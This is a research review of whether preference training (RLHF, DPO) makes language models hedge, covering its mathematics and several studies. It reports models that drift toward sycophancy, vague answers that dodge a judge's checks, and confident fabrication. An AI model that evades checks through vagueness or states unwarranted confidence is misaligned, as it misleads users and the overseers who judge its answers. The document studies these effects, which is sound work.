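# Does training on human feedback make language models hedge? The evidence, and how to test it against reference answers

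## How preference training works and what counts as a hedged answer

Large language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and they learn to do this by predicting the next token across a very large body of writing. Companies then train them further to make assistants such as ChatGPT. In part of this training, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm shifts the model toward the kind of answer they picked. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

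Hedging is a linguistics term for language that stops short of full commitment. In a broad sense, it includes "It may rain", "that depends what you mean" and "opinions differ". Many users find that assistants hedge a lot, and a common explanation is that raters reward caution, so RLHF makes models more cautious. Other researchers have found that raters mark down expressed uncertainty, in which case the same training should make models overconfident. Some of the hedging may also come from the way people test models. To choose between these explanations, we need to know how the training changes a model's behavior and which behaviors count as hedging.

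The term RLHF-style training covers any training that adjusts a model toward answers that people, or models standing in for people, preferred.

### The training stages

The starting point is the base model, which has only learned to continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops. It is hard to say how often a base model hedges, because it hedges about as much as the kind of document the prompt resembles.

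In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue the next-token training on example questions with good answers to produce the SFT model. Lambert reports that the early recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT, in 2022, used about 10,000 such examples and that Tülu 3 used about a million. The model learns to imitate these examples, so if the people or models who wrote them hedged, the SFT model will hedge too, before preference training begins. The right baseline for a claim about RLHF is therefore the SFT model, not the base model.

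Then developers collect preference pairs. The SFT model writes two answers to one prompt, and a rater marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. From many such pairs they train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, then

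P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, while the answer with the higher reward has about a 62% chance if the difference is 0.5 and about 88% if it is 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert explains that the usual reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns a whole answer into one number, so hedging gets no separate score. If raters chose longer answers, and those answers happened to contain more caveats, the reward model could end up rewarding caveats even though nobody intended it to.

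In the last stage, the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (classically PPO, proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of the SFT model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate, and stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers. A larger β keeps the model closer to the SFT model and gives the reward less influence.

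Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They observed that a reward and the ideal trained model determine each other. For any trained model, the reward for which it would be ideal is β times the logarithm of a ratio, up to a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The ratio is the probability the trained model gives an answer divided by the probability the SFT model gave it. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so the common term cancels and DPO can use the log ratios, multiplied by β, in place of the rewards. DPO aims at the same penalised objective as PPO.

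The preferences need not come from people. Rafailov and colleagues mention work in which a language model labels the pairs and people supply only a written rubric. In other versions, a model grades each answer against a list of criteria, and the grade serves as the reward. A preference for hedging may then come from the judge (the person or model that grades the answers) or from whoever wrote the rubric, rather than from crowd workers.

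Current recipes are longer than this sketch. Lambert describes how Tülu 3 was fine-tuned, then trained on about a million preference pairs, then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Leading models in 2026 go through many rounds of training, and some developers train several specialist models and distil them into one. Comparing a released assistant with its base model therefore shows the combined effect of all these stages, not just preference training.

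### How a small preference becomes a large shift

Suppose that every answer to some prompt is either hedged or plain, that all the hedged ones have the same reward, and that all the plain ones do. Write d for the reward of a hedged answer minus the reward of a plain one. Then there is an exact result for the ideal trained model, the one that best balances reward against the penalty:

odds of a hedged answer after training = odds before training × exp(d / β)

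where the odds are the hedged share divided by the plain share. The formula follows from the general solution in Rafailov and colleagues, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward / β) and then rescales so that everything sums to one. Divide the hedged total by the plain total and the rescaling drops out. There is also a more direct way to see it. Raising the hedged share slightly gains d per unit. It costs β times the amount by which the log odds have already moved from their starting value. The optimum lies where gain and cost are equal, so the log odds move by d / β.

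If an SFT model hedges in 20% of its answers, the odds of hedging are 0.25. With a reward advantage of 0.5 for hedging and β at 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds rise to about 37, and the hedged share to about 97%. A reward disadvantage of the same size would reduce the share to about 0.2%. The table shows these cases and some milder ones.

| Reward for hedging, relative to a plain answer | How often raters pick the hedged answer | Hedged share after training, β = 0.1 | Hedged share after training, β = 0.5 |
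|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 62% | 97% | 40% |
| +0.1 | 52% | 40% | 23% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 8% | 17% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 0.2% | 8% |

In the middle rows, raters who pick the hedged answer 52 times in 100 look indifferent, and a small study could not distinguish them from raters who pick it 48 times. Yet with a weak penalty, the two groups would produce models that hedge in 40% and 8% of their answers. A small bias among raters can therefore matter a good deal, and its direction determines whether training increases or reduces hedging.

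Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the theorem holds for any property that an answer either has or lacks. (Their β is the inverse of the quantity used here, so a larger β means stronger optimisation.) To test the sign prediction, they added a user's wrong guess or objection to factual questions, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then drew N answers from an SFT model and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, the kept answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where the average reward favoured agreement, and less often where it favoured correction. There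 is no reason to expect the same percentages for hedging, but the link between the sign of the reward difference and the direction of the change should carry over.

It carries over with some complications, however, because this kind of training reweights answers that the SFT model already gives. If the model never hedges on a question, there are no hedged answers to make more likely. If it hedges 0.1% of the time, even the factor of 148 raises that share to only about 13%. Shapira and colleagues also point out that the shift nearly disappears when the starting model almost always answers one way.

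Hedged answers also do not all earn the same reward, so the correct multiplier is the average of exp(reward / β) over the hedged answers, divided by the same average over the plain ones. High-scoring answers have a disproportionate effect on these averages. Suppose every plain answer scores 0, nine hedged answers in ten score −0.2, and the tenth scores +0.5. Hedging is worse on average, by 0.13. With β at 1, the hedged share falls from 20% to about 18%. With β at 0.1, it rises to about 79%, and nearly all of those hedged answers are of the rare high-scoring kind. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts whether hedging will rise or fall when the penalty is strong, but can predict the wrong direction when it is weak.

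Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward to mixed pairs, which here means comparisons between a hedged answer and a plain one. Pairs in which both answers hedge, or neither does, cannot create the gap. Winning most of the mixed pairs does not guarantee hedged answers a higher average reward, since a few losses by wide margins can outweigh many narrow wins.

This analysis describes an ideal endpoint. Real reward models learn from a limited number of comparisons, and real training runs stop early, so we should not expect an actual model to match the percentages in the table. We should still expect it to tend toward extremes. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the loss of variety follows from the objective, regardless of the algorithm used to optimize it.

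### Five forms of hedging

A hedged answer stops short of a plain commitment, and it can do so in at least five ways. These are easiest to tell apart as answers to the same question, such as "How long should I boil an egg?"

| Form | Answer | What it holds back on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seven minutes in boiling water. | Nothing |
| Weakener | I think about seven minutes, but I'm not sure. | Confidence |
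| Vagueness | Boil it until it is done. Eggs differ, times vary, and the result depends on several factors. | Content |
| Caveat | Seven minutes in boiling water. High in the mountains it takes longer. | Scope |
| Clarifying question | Do you want the yolk runny or firm? | What the request means |
| Pluralist framing | Some cooks boil it for seven minutes. Others take the pan off the heat and let the egg stand. Both ways have their defenders. | The choice between positions |

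A weakener is a phrase that lowers expressed confidence, and a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", raises it. A vague answer makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Vagueness is the hardest form to catch because it need not contain any cautious words. A caveat is a stated limit, exception or warning, and the answer it qualifies may still be definite. A model uses a clarifying question to ask what the user means before it answers. Pluralist framing presents several defensible positions without endorsing any.

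A reply can combine several of these forms, and none of them is a fault in itself. The question about the yolk is arguably the best reply in the table, because the right cooking time depends on the answer. The remark about mountains is useful only to readers at high altitude, such as those in La Paz.

These forms should be kept apart because a rater may like one and dislike another. Raters could reward caveats as a sign of thoroughness and punish "I'm not sure" as a sign of ignorance. The same training would then increase one kind of hedging and reduce another, and two researchers who counted different forms would report opposite effects of RLHF without either having made a mistake. Much of the research counts weakeners, which are easy to find. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, study epistemic markers, defined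 as words and phrases that express ambiguity, caution or indecisiveness about a text's content. They had a language model extract the markers sentence by sentence. When they checked 300 samples by hand, it had missed none, and 97% of what it extracted was correct. This method works well for weakeners but would miss the vague answer about the egg.

Any of the five forms can be a genuine marker of uncertainty or what Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls performed hesitancy, wording that sounds doubtful but tells the reader nothing about the evidence. His example of a genuine marker is "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory", where each qualification describes the evidence. In 225 argumentative texts, a third of them by language models, he found performed hesitancy at about twice the density in the models' writing as in the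 human writing. But his prompts told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human texts were already published essays and articles, written without those instructions. The prompts may therefore explain some of the difference. The study also has no SFT model for comparison, so it cannot link performed hesitancy to preference training.

Whichever form of hedging a researcher counts, someone has to label answers as hedged or not, and two labellers will sometimes disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how much they agree beyond what chance alone would produce. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when the labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. The correction for chance matters when hedges are rare. If two labellers each mark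 10% of answers as hedged and agree on 90% of all answers, kappa is only 0.44, because chance alone would produce 82% agreement.

### Three meanings of "favours hedging"

Even with the forms settled and the labels reliable, the claim that RLHF favours hedging can mean several things.

The claim that preference training makes models hedge can mean that the trained model hedges more than the SFT model did. One can test this by giving both models the same questions. The claim doesn't imply that the extra hedging is bad.

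The claim can also mean that the trained model hedges more than the raters want. Training might amplify a mild preference, as in the worked example, where raters pick the hedged answer in 62% of pairs and the trained model hedges 97% of the time. An inaccurate reward model could also cause this, for example by scoring caveats highly when raters preferred the answers for their length. Testing this claim requires asking the raters what they think of the trained model's answers.

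Users who complain about hedging usually mean a third thing, that the model hedges more than the question warrants. Neither the SFT model nor the raters are the right standard for this, since both may be wrong. The test needs a reference answer fixed in advance, which can be a single answer, a set of answers or a list of criteria. A hedge is warranted when the reference answer also contains it, or when the evidence on the question justifies it.

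These claims are independent. Suppose that, on a set of questions, the SFT model hedges 20% of the time and the trained model 40%. The raters would want a hedge on 50% of the questions, and the evidence warrants one on 60%. RLHF has doubled the hedging, but the model still hedges less than the raters want and less than it should. Someone could accurately cite this model as a case of RLHF causing hedging, and someone else could accurately cite it as a case of an overconfident RLHF model.

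A forecaster or model is calibrated if its confidence fits the facts, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level. Liu and Cohan distinguish this from what they call faithful calibration, a match between the confidence a model expresses in words and the confidence it actually has. They estimate the model's actual confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the new answers do not contradict the original. A model can be faithfully calibrated but badly calibrated to the facts if it has high confidence in false claims and expresses that confidence accurately.

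In tests of 13 models on 11 datasets, the average confidence behind a given marker held fairly steady within one dataset but shifted between datasets. For GPT-5, the typical error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on questions from a different one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the models were told to use a marker when uncertain, the tests show how well they hedge on request but not how often they would hedge unprompted. The results suggest that "I think" has no fixed meaning, even within one model, and that counting weakeners is a poor substitute for checking whether each was warranted.

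## The view that preference training rewards hedged answers

Preference training could make models hedge even if hedged answers earn only slightly more reward, because a small difference in reward can produce a large change in behavior. Hedged answers might earn more for three plausible reasons. Raters may seldom notice when a vague claim is wrong. A reward averaged over raters who disagree may favor answers that none of them objects to. And if the chosen answers happen to hedge more, for any reason, the reward model may learn to give hedging itself a higher score.

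### Vague claims are hard to prove wrong

Suppose a rater compares two answers about the benefits of exercise. One makes five specific claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. All five are true only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), so a rater who checks everything will find a mistake in 41% of such answers. The other answer is only that exercise supports health and enhances well-being, which is too vague for the rater to find a mistake in. If the rater gives one point for specific content and subtracts k points for finding any mistake, the specific answer scores 1 − 0.41k on average. The vague answer scores zero, which is higher when k is above about 2.4.

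Preference training rewards hedged answers only if raters are careful enough to catch errors but don't mind answers that say little. A rater who catches only half of the false claims finds a mistake in 23% of the specific answers. The penalty for a mistake then has to rise to about 4.4 points for the vague answer to score as well on average as the specific one. A rater who checks nothing has no reason to prefer the vague answer.

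Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, suggest that vague statements escape punishment in this way because they are less falsifiable. They tested whether reward models favour answers that are vague, long, formatted as lists, full of jargon or sycophantic, but they did not test why vague statements might escape punishment. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o write two versions of an answer, using a rewriting protocol meant to change only that feature. For vagueness, they used 78 human-written questions about research on language processing and 22 generated ones on similar topics, because they considered a vague answer to a scientific question a clear fault.

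Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. Crowd workers judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because these often required expert knowledge. They then used the same pairs to test four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, and three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

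The reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs, much more often than people preferred it, and they contradicted the human majority in more than half of the pairs. The three model judges also favoured vague answers more than people did, and they differed most from people on vagueness and length. The reward models also scored the jargon-heavy version higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people, and the longer version higher in 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people.

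With 100 pairs, the sampling error on the 61% is roughly ten points either way, so the reward models may have had almost no preference between vague and specific answers. The evidence that they differed from the human judges is stronger. The judges agreed with one another more on vagueness than on any other feature, and the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that the judges were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs. However, the judges had designed the test themselves and could presumably recognise the vague version.

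The reward models may also have been responding to something other than vagueness. The instruction for the vague version was to write an overview that sounds comprehensive and touches briefly on many aspects of the topic. In the paper's example, the vague answer covers eight topics, each with its own heading, including "Data Utilization" and "Prospective Trajectories". A reward model that favors breadth or headings would score this answer highly even if vagueness did not raise the score.

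The experts in the study marked vague answers down, while the reward models were lenient toward them. This counts against the explanation that raters let vague claims pass. A defender of that explanation could reply that experts are the wrong people to ask. Ordinary raters may not notice that an answer about an unfamiliar field contains almost no information, and the study did not show them the vagueness pairs.

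*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) reports experiments that trained a language model against such rewards, which Bharadwaj and colleagues did not do. The task was to write long descriptions of pictures, where false and missing claims are both easy to count. A judge (Gemini 3 Pro) compared each description with the picture and supplied the reward. In one set-up, the judge gave each description a single mark out of ten and was told to penalise invented details more than omissions. Training on these marks quickly produced shorter descriptions with fewer inventions and more omissions. When the judge had no reference description to compare with, the model's score for reporting the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 31.1 on a public benchmark.

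In another set-up, the judge listed each error separately and graded it as minor, medium or major, with false claims graded as major and omissions as medium. The researchers then varied how much more heavily they penalized serious errors, and counted the errors per caption on 160 test images.

| Cost of a minor, medium and major error | Invented details per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
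| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

As the penalty for a false claim rose relative to the penalty for an omission, the trained model asserted less, as the argument about falsifiability predicts. This is a change in the model's behavior, not just in a score. But the reward came from a model judge instead of human labels, and leaving out a detail is not quite the same as hedging.

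*ClaimDiff-RL* also includes a penalty aimed at hedging proper. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "appears to", "roughly" and "hard to tell", as well as constructions that offer two alternatives where the caption should pick one. The model may use one such phrase for every 90 words without cost. Beyond that allowance,

reward after penalty = reward × exp(−0.1 × number of excess hedges)

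so one excess hedge costs about 10% of the reward, and five cost about 39%. The judge separately treats a hedge as an error when the picture settles the matter and accepts it when the picture is unclear. The penalty makes no such distinction, so a caption of a blurry photograph can lose reward for hedges that were warranted.

It is less certain that the model was already hedging before the penalty was added. *ClaimDiff-RL* introduces the penalty by describing what the model "may" do to reduce its explicit errors. Its list of limitations says that this penalty and another safeguard reduce "some observed shortcuts". This suggests that some hedging occurred during training, but it doesn't establish how much, or even that hedging was one of those shortcuts. The penalty is better evidence of what the designers expected from this kind of reward than of what the model did.

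### Averaging over raters who disagree

Raters disagree about the right answer to some questions, most obviously those about politics and morals. For example, half of the raters might favour "yes" and half "no", while a balanced answer might mildly please both groups.

| Answer | Value to the "yes" group | Value to the "no" group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| No | −2 | +2 | 0 |
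| Balanced | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The balanced answer has the highest average score, although neither group likes it best. A reward model that gave each answer its average score would therefore push the language model toward balanced answers, even if every rater wanted a straight answer.

However, reward models are trained on choices, not on these values. If each group chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the "yes" group picks the balanced answer over "yes" 18% of the time, and the "no" group picks it 92% of the time. When the two groups' choices are pooled, the balanced answer wins 55% of these comparisons and, by symmetry, 55% of those against "no". A reward model fitted to the pooled choices will score the balanced answer 0.21 higher than either alternative, less than half of the true average gap of 0.5. Even so, with β at 0.1, that lead multiplies the odds of a balanced answer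 by about 8.5. A model that initially gave balanced answers 20% of the time would then give them 68% of the time.

The shrinkage points to a hidden assumption in the averaging argument, that raters are inconsistent. The balanced answer wins because people dislike the opposing answer more than they mind the compromise. Pairwise choices carry information about the strength of these preferences only if raters sometimes choose the answer they like less, and do so more often when the two are close. If every rater always picks the answer they value more, the "yes" group always chooses "yes" over the balanced answer and the "no" group always chooses the balanced answer over "yes". These comparisons then split evenly, as do those between "yes" and "no". The reward model therefore learns no difference between the three answers, even in the case that most favours the averaging argument.

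It also fails when one group is large. Once the "yes" group makes up more than 62.5% of the raters, the average value of "yes" rises above 0.5 and the plain answer wins. With a reward model fitted to choices, the plain answer starts to win at about 59% if all three pairings are equally common. A rater pool recruited from one country, or screened for agreement with the developer's staff, could easily be that one-sided on a question that divides the wider public.

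The result reverses if raters dislike evasion. If the balanced answer is worth −0.5 to each group, it wins only 45% of comparisons with either plain answer, and training pushes against it by the same 0.21. In this symmetric example, the direction of the push depends on whether people value the balanced answer above or below the midpoint between the answer they like and the one they reject. Only data on raters' preferences can show which is the case.

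Averaging also does not explain hedging on questions where raters agree, such as how to boil an egg. If everyone values the correct answer at +2 and a hedged one at +0.5, averaging leaves those scores unchanged and the correct answer wins. Nor does it explain hedging on some contested questions, where users rate the replies to their own prompts and the wording shows which side they are on. A reward model can then learn a different score for each side, which would encourage flattery more than balance. At most, averaging explains hedging on questions that split the raters fairly evenly and whose wording does not show which side a rater is on.

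### Hedging as a learned sign of quality

Reward models can learn to favor a feature that merely accompanied the answers raters chose, and they may need very few examples to do so. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every answer that contained a list from a set of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested it on pairs of answers that were identical except that one used a list, and it scored the list version higher 51% of the time. That figure rose to 71.5% when 0.14% of the training data consisted of pairs in which the chosen answer had a list and the rejected answer was the same text without it. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. When Zhang and colleagues trained language models with similarly biased reward models, the share of answers with lists and bold text increased. The increase was largest when the reward model kept scoring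 the language model's latest answers during training.

This evidence is by analogy, since it concerns lists rather than hedges. The two answers in each added pair also differed only in their use of lists. In ordinary preference data, a hedged answer will also differ from its rival in length, tone and accuracy, and the reward model may base its score on any of these.

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, come closer to studying hedging itself, though only by accident. They tested whether a reward model trained to prefer harmful advice in one field would also prefer it in others. For a harmless comparison, they further trained a strong public reward model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair marked as chosen. The politer answers happened to contain 37% more hedge words.

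They then scored 799 new pairs, each with one harmful and one sound answer, and checked whether the answer with more hedge words tended to get a higher reward. The rank correlation between the difference in reward and the difference in hedge words was 0.07 before the politeness training and 0.26 after it. A rank correlation is 0 if two orderings are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. Nobody had labelled any answer for hedging, so the reward model seems to have learned to reward it as a side effect.

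However, most of the difference in hedging came from length. The politer answers were 29% longer, and they contained about 4.4 hedge words per hundred tokens, against 4.1 for the rejected answers. They also tended to be less specific, and in 41% of pairs they had an exclamation mark where the other answer had none. In a printed example about afternoon headaches, the chosen reply is warm and recommends water and breaks, while the rejected one lists caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes. The rejected reply is also the more hedged of the two, with frequent use of "might", "generally" and "in many cases".

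A correlation can also rise because the other influences on the score have shrunk. The politeness training cut the standard deviation of the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers from 13.3 to 2.3. If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, which is only roughly right, a one-standard-deviation difference in hedging went with about 0.9 points of reward before the training and about 0.6 after it. By this estimate, hedging gained influence only relative to other features of the answers. The relative influence is what matters if developers rescale rewards before using them, but with raw rewards and a fixed β, the pull toward hedging would have weakened slightly.

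The starting figure of 0.07 means that the reward model's scores barely tracked hedging, even after training on about 26 million preference pairs. This is some evidence against the claim that such data reliably produces a strong reward for hedge words. It does not show that ordinary preference data is neutral about hedging, because one answer in every test pair was harmful, and that may have masked subtler influences on the scores.

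Puri and Prakash report that the reward model never scored the harmful answer above the sound one before the politeness training, but did so in 9.5% of pairs afterwards. The harmful answers in this test set contained more hedge words on average (3.4 against 2.6), so a reward for hedging might account for some of these errors. A reward for reassurance might also account for some, since both the politer answers and the harmful ones also offered reassurance.

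This mechanism requires the chosen answers in real preference data to hedge more than the rejected ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for such imbalances in 2,500 pairs from the training data for their four reward models. When only one answer used a list, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They report no comparable preference for vague answers. Vagueness correlated with the human labels about as strongly in the training data as in their test pairs, where people chose the vague answer much less often than the reward models did.

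The reward models' bias toward vague answers therefore probably did not come from labels that favoured vagueness. It may have come from features that accompany vagueness, such as lists, or from the language model each reward model was built on. Results from Zhang and colleagues give some support to the second possibility. After they removed all answers with bold text from the training pairs, their reward model still scored the bold version of an answer higher 57.5% of the time.

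Whatever its origin, developers can easily remove much of reward models' preference for vague answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer was vague, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to make it vague, and trained the reward models further on 1,000 of the resulting pairs. The share of test pairs in which the vague answer scored higher fell by about 30 points, and the models' disagreement with the human majority fell by about 23. Scores on a general benchmark for reward models hardly changed. The preference for vagueness therefore depends on the particular data and reward model, and preference training need not produce it.

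### Vagueness is not the same as an honest caveat

The best evidence for this view concerns vagueness, and critics can object that a vague answer is nearly the opposite of an honest caveat. "This is probably a tension headache, but see a doctor today if you also have a fever" contains a weakener and a caveat, yet it is specific and useful, and it could be proved wrong. The vague answer in the example from Bharadwaj and colleagues calls its subject "multifaceted" and expresses no doubt anywhere. A reward model could score that answer highly and still give low scores to every answer that contains "I'm not sure".

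One reply from defenders of the view is that different forms of hedging can serve the same purpose. The captions "possibly a dog" and "an animal" both avoid a claim that a checker could count as false, and a model under pressure to avoid errors may use either. *ClaimDiff-RL* penalizes both weakeners and either-or phrases, which suggests that its design reflects the same idea. This reply works only where the judge accepts weakeners. If the judge treats "possibly" as an admission of ignorance, the model can still avoid errors by being vague, but not by adding weakeners.

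Supporters of this view can also point out that Puri and Prakash counted hedge words rather than measuring vagueness, and found a link with reward that nobody had intended. This reply is weak for now, because much of the difference in hedging came from length. It would be much stronger if the link held in pairs matched for length, politeness and content, where only the hedge words differ.

The objection does not apply to the averaging argument, which is about answers that openly set out two positions. Such an answer may be exactly what the evidence warrants when informed people disagree. But that also means the argument gives little support to the complaint that assistants hedge too much.

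Some reward models and judges favour answers that avoid checkable claims, and a language model trained on such rewards will make fewer of them. This remaining claim is narrower than the popular one, and it is compatible with raters punishing open admissions of doubt. A model that loses reward both for mistakes and for saying that it is unsure can avoid both penalties by writing broad, confident sentences that nobody can show to be wrong.

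## The view that preference training punishes expressed uncertainty

Preference training punishes a model for admitting doubt only if raters, or the reward models trained on their choices, score such answers lower. Many researchers believe they do. On this account, raters take a confident tone as a sign of competence, reward models learn the association, and the trained model sounds more certain than its accuracy warrants. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) makes the strongest version of this claim, arguing that raters penalise answers that admit uncertainty and that confident fabrication is therefore a structural consequence of RLHF. The paper offers a philosophical argument and no new data. The evidence comes from other researchers' experiments on raters, reward models and trained models, and it is much stronger for reward models than for raters.

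### Raters and confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test. Five language models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under instructions the raters could not see. One instruction asked for a cautious and uncertain tone, another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Separate groups of crowd workers rated the 1,500 answers for quality, for assertiveness and for particular kinds of error. Quality and assertiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.68.

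That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rating form asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and a reader who thinks an answer is good will probably also call it persuasive. Hosking and colleagues say that the causal direction is unclear. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and refusal lowered quality scores more than any other fault in the study. Raters may therefore have disliked cautious answers partly because more of them were refusals.

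Their results on errors are more informative. The researchers themselves checked a sample of the answers and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The table shows the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers' figure | Researchers' figure |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious tone | 7.1% | 12.5% |
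| Assertive tone | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the most errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so each figure could be off by about ten percentage points, and the true order of the three is uncertain. But the difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be sampling error. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

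This weakens the argument that raters push models toward vagueness by catching specific mistakes. In the earlier example, a rater gave one point for five specific claims and subtracted k points if they found any mistake. If raters catch one false claim in eleven, which is roughly the crowd's rate on assertive answers, a vague answer scores as well as a specific one only when k exceeds 22, and few raters can be that severe.

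Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a bias against doubt in four public preference datasets available in 2023. They used pattern matching to find expressions of uncertainty (weakeners) and certainty (strengtheners). Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So about 47% of the texts with a weakener were chosen, compared with about 48% of those with a strengthener.

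So these raters slightly favoured answers with no remarks about confidence, and did not reward confident phrases. They also showed a modest bias against doubt. Zhou and colleagues report that, in direct comparisons, texts with weakeners won 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners.

But a plain answer may already sound confident. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time, whether it opened with a strengthener or a plain statement. When it opened with a weakener, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. If raters read answers the same way, a model can sound confident just by leaving out weakeners.

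### A small gap in the data and a large gap in the scores

Zhou and colleagues then tested an open-source reward model trained on those four datasets. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with responses in 30 common phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86.

The reward gap between plain statements and weakeners is 5.89 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap that large means raters would pick the plain answer 99.7% of the time, but the data show no preference close to that strong. A 47% chance of being chosen corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.12, a fiftieth of the gap in the scores.

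The test is probably part of the explanation. In the datasets, a weakener is a few words in a longer text, and the two texts in a pair differ in many other ways. In the test, the response was a phrase such as "I think it's", so the reward model had little else to score. Strengtheners also lost 3.21 points relative to plain statements. More than half of the drop for weakeners may therefore have been a penalty for any comment on confidence, or just for unnecessary words. Reward models can also exaggerate a slight imbalance in their training data, as Zhang and colleagues found with lists.

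The small gap would matter even without any exaggeration. With a reward disadvantage of 0.12 and β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a weakener by about 0.3, so a model that used weakeners in 20% of its answers would then use them in about 7%. But a bias this slight could easily be reversed in a dataset with different raters or questions. The scores from one reward model do not show that people in general strongly dislike expressed doubt.

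Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared copies of the same answer that differed only in their stated confidence, which avoided the problem of texts that differ in several ways. They took pairs of better and worse answers from a public test set for reward models and added a line with a random confidence score to each copy, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. They scored the copies with a conventional reward model and with a DPO-trained language model, whose probabilities imply a reward. Both models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse one of its pair.

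Preference datasets seldom contain numerical confidence scores, as Leng and colleagues note, so raters probably did not teach this bias directly. The reward models may have generalised from penalising weakeners. They may also have treated "Confidence: 9" as a good mark, as nine out of ten is almost everywhere else. The second explanation would have little to do with how raters react to "I'm not sure".

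### Trained models before and after

A bias in the reward matters only if it changes the model trained on it. Zhou and colleagues compared three GPT-3 models from OpenAI at successive stages of training: a base model, an SFT model and an RLHF model. When prompted to express how certain they were, the base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. The same reversal appeared between the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, but the chat version had gone through both SFT and RLHF. The evidence that preference training rather than SFT caused the change therefore comes only from comparing OpenAI's SFT and RLHF models, which may have differed in other ways too.

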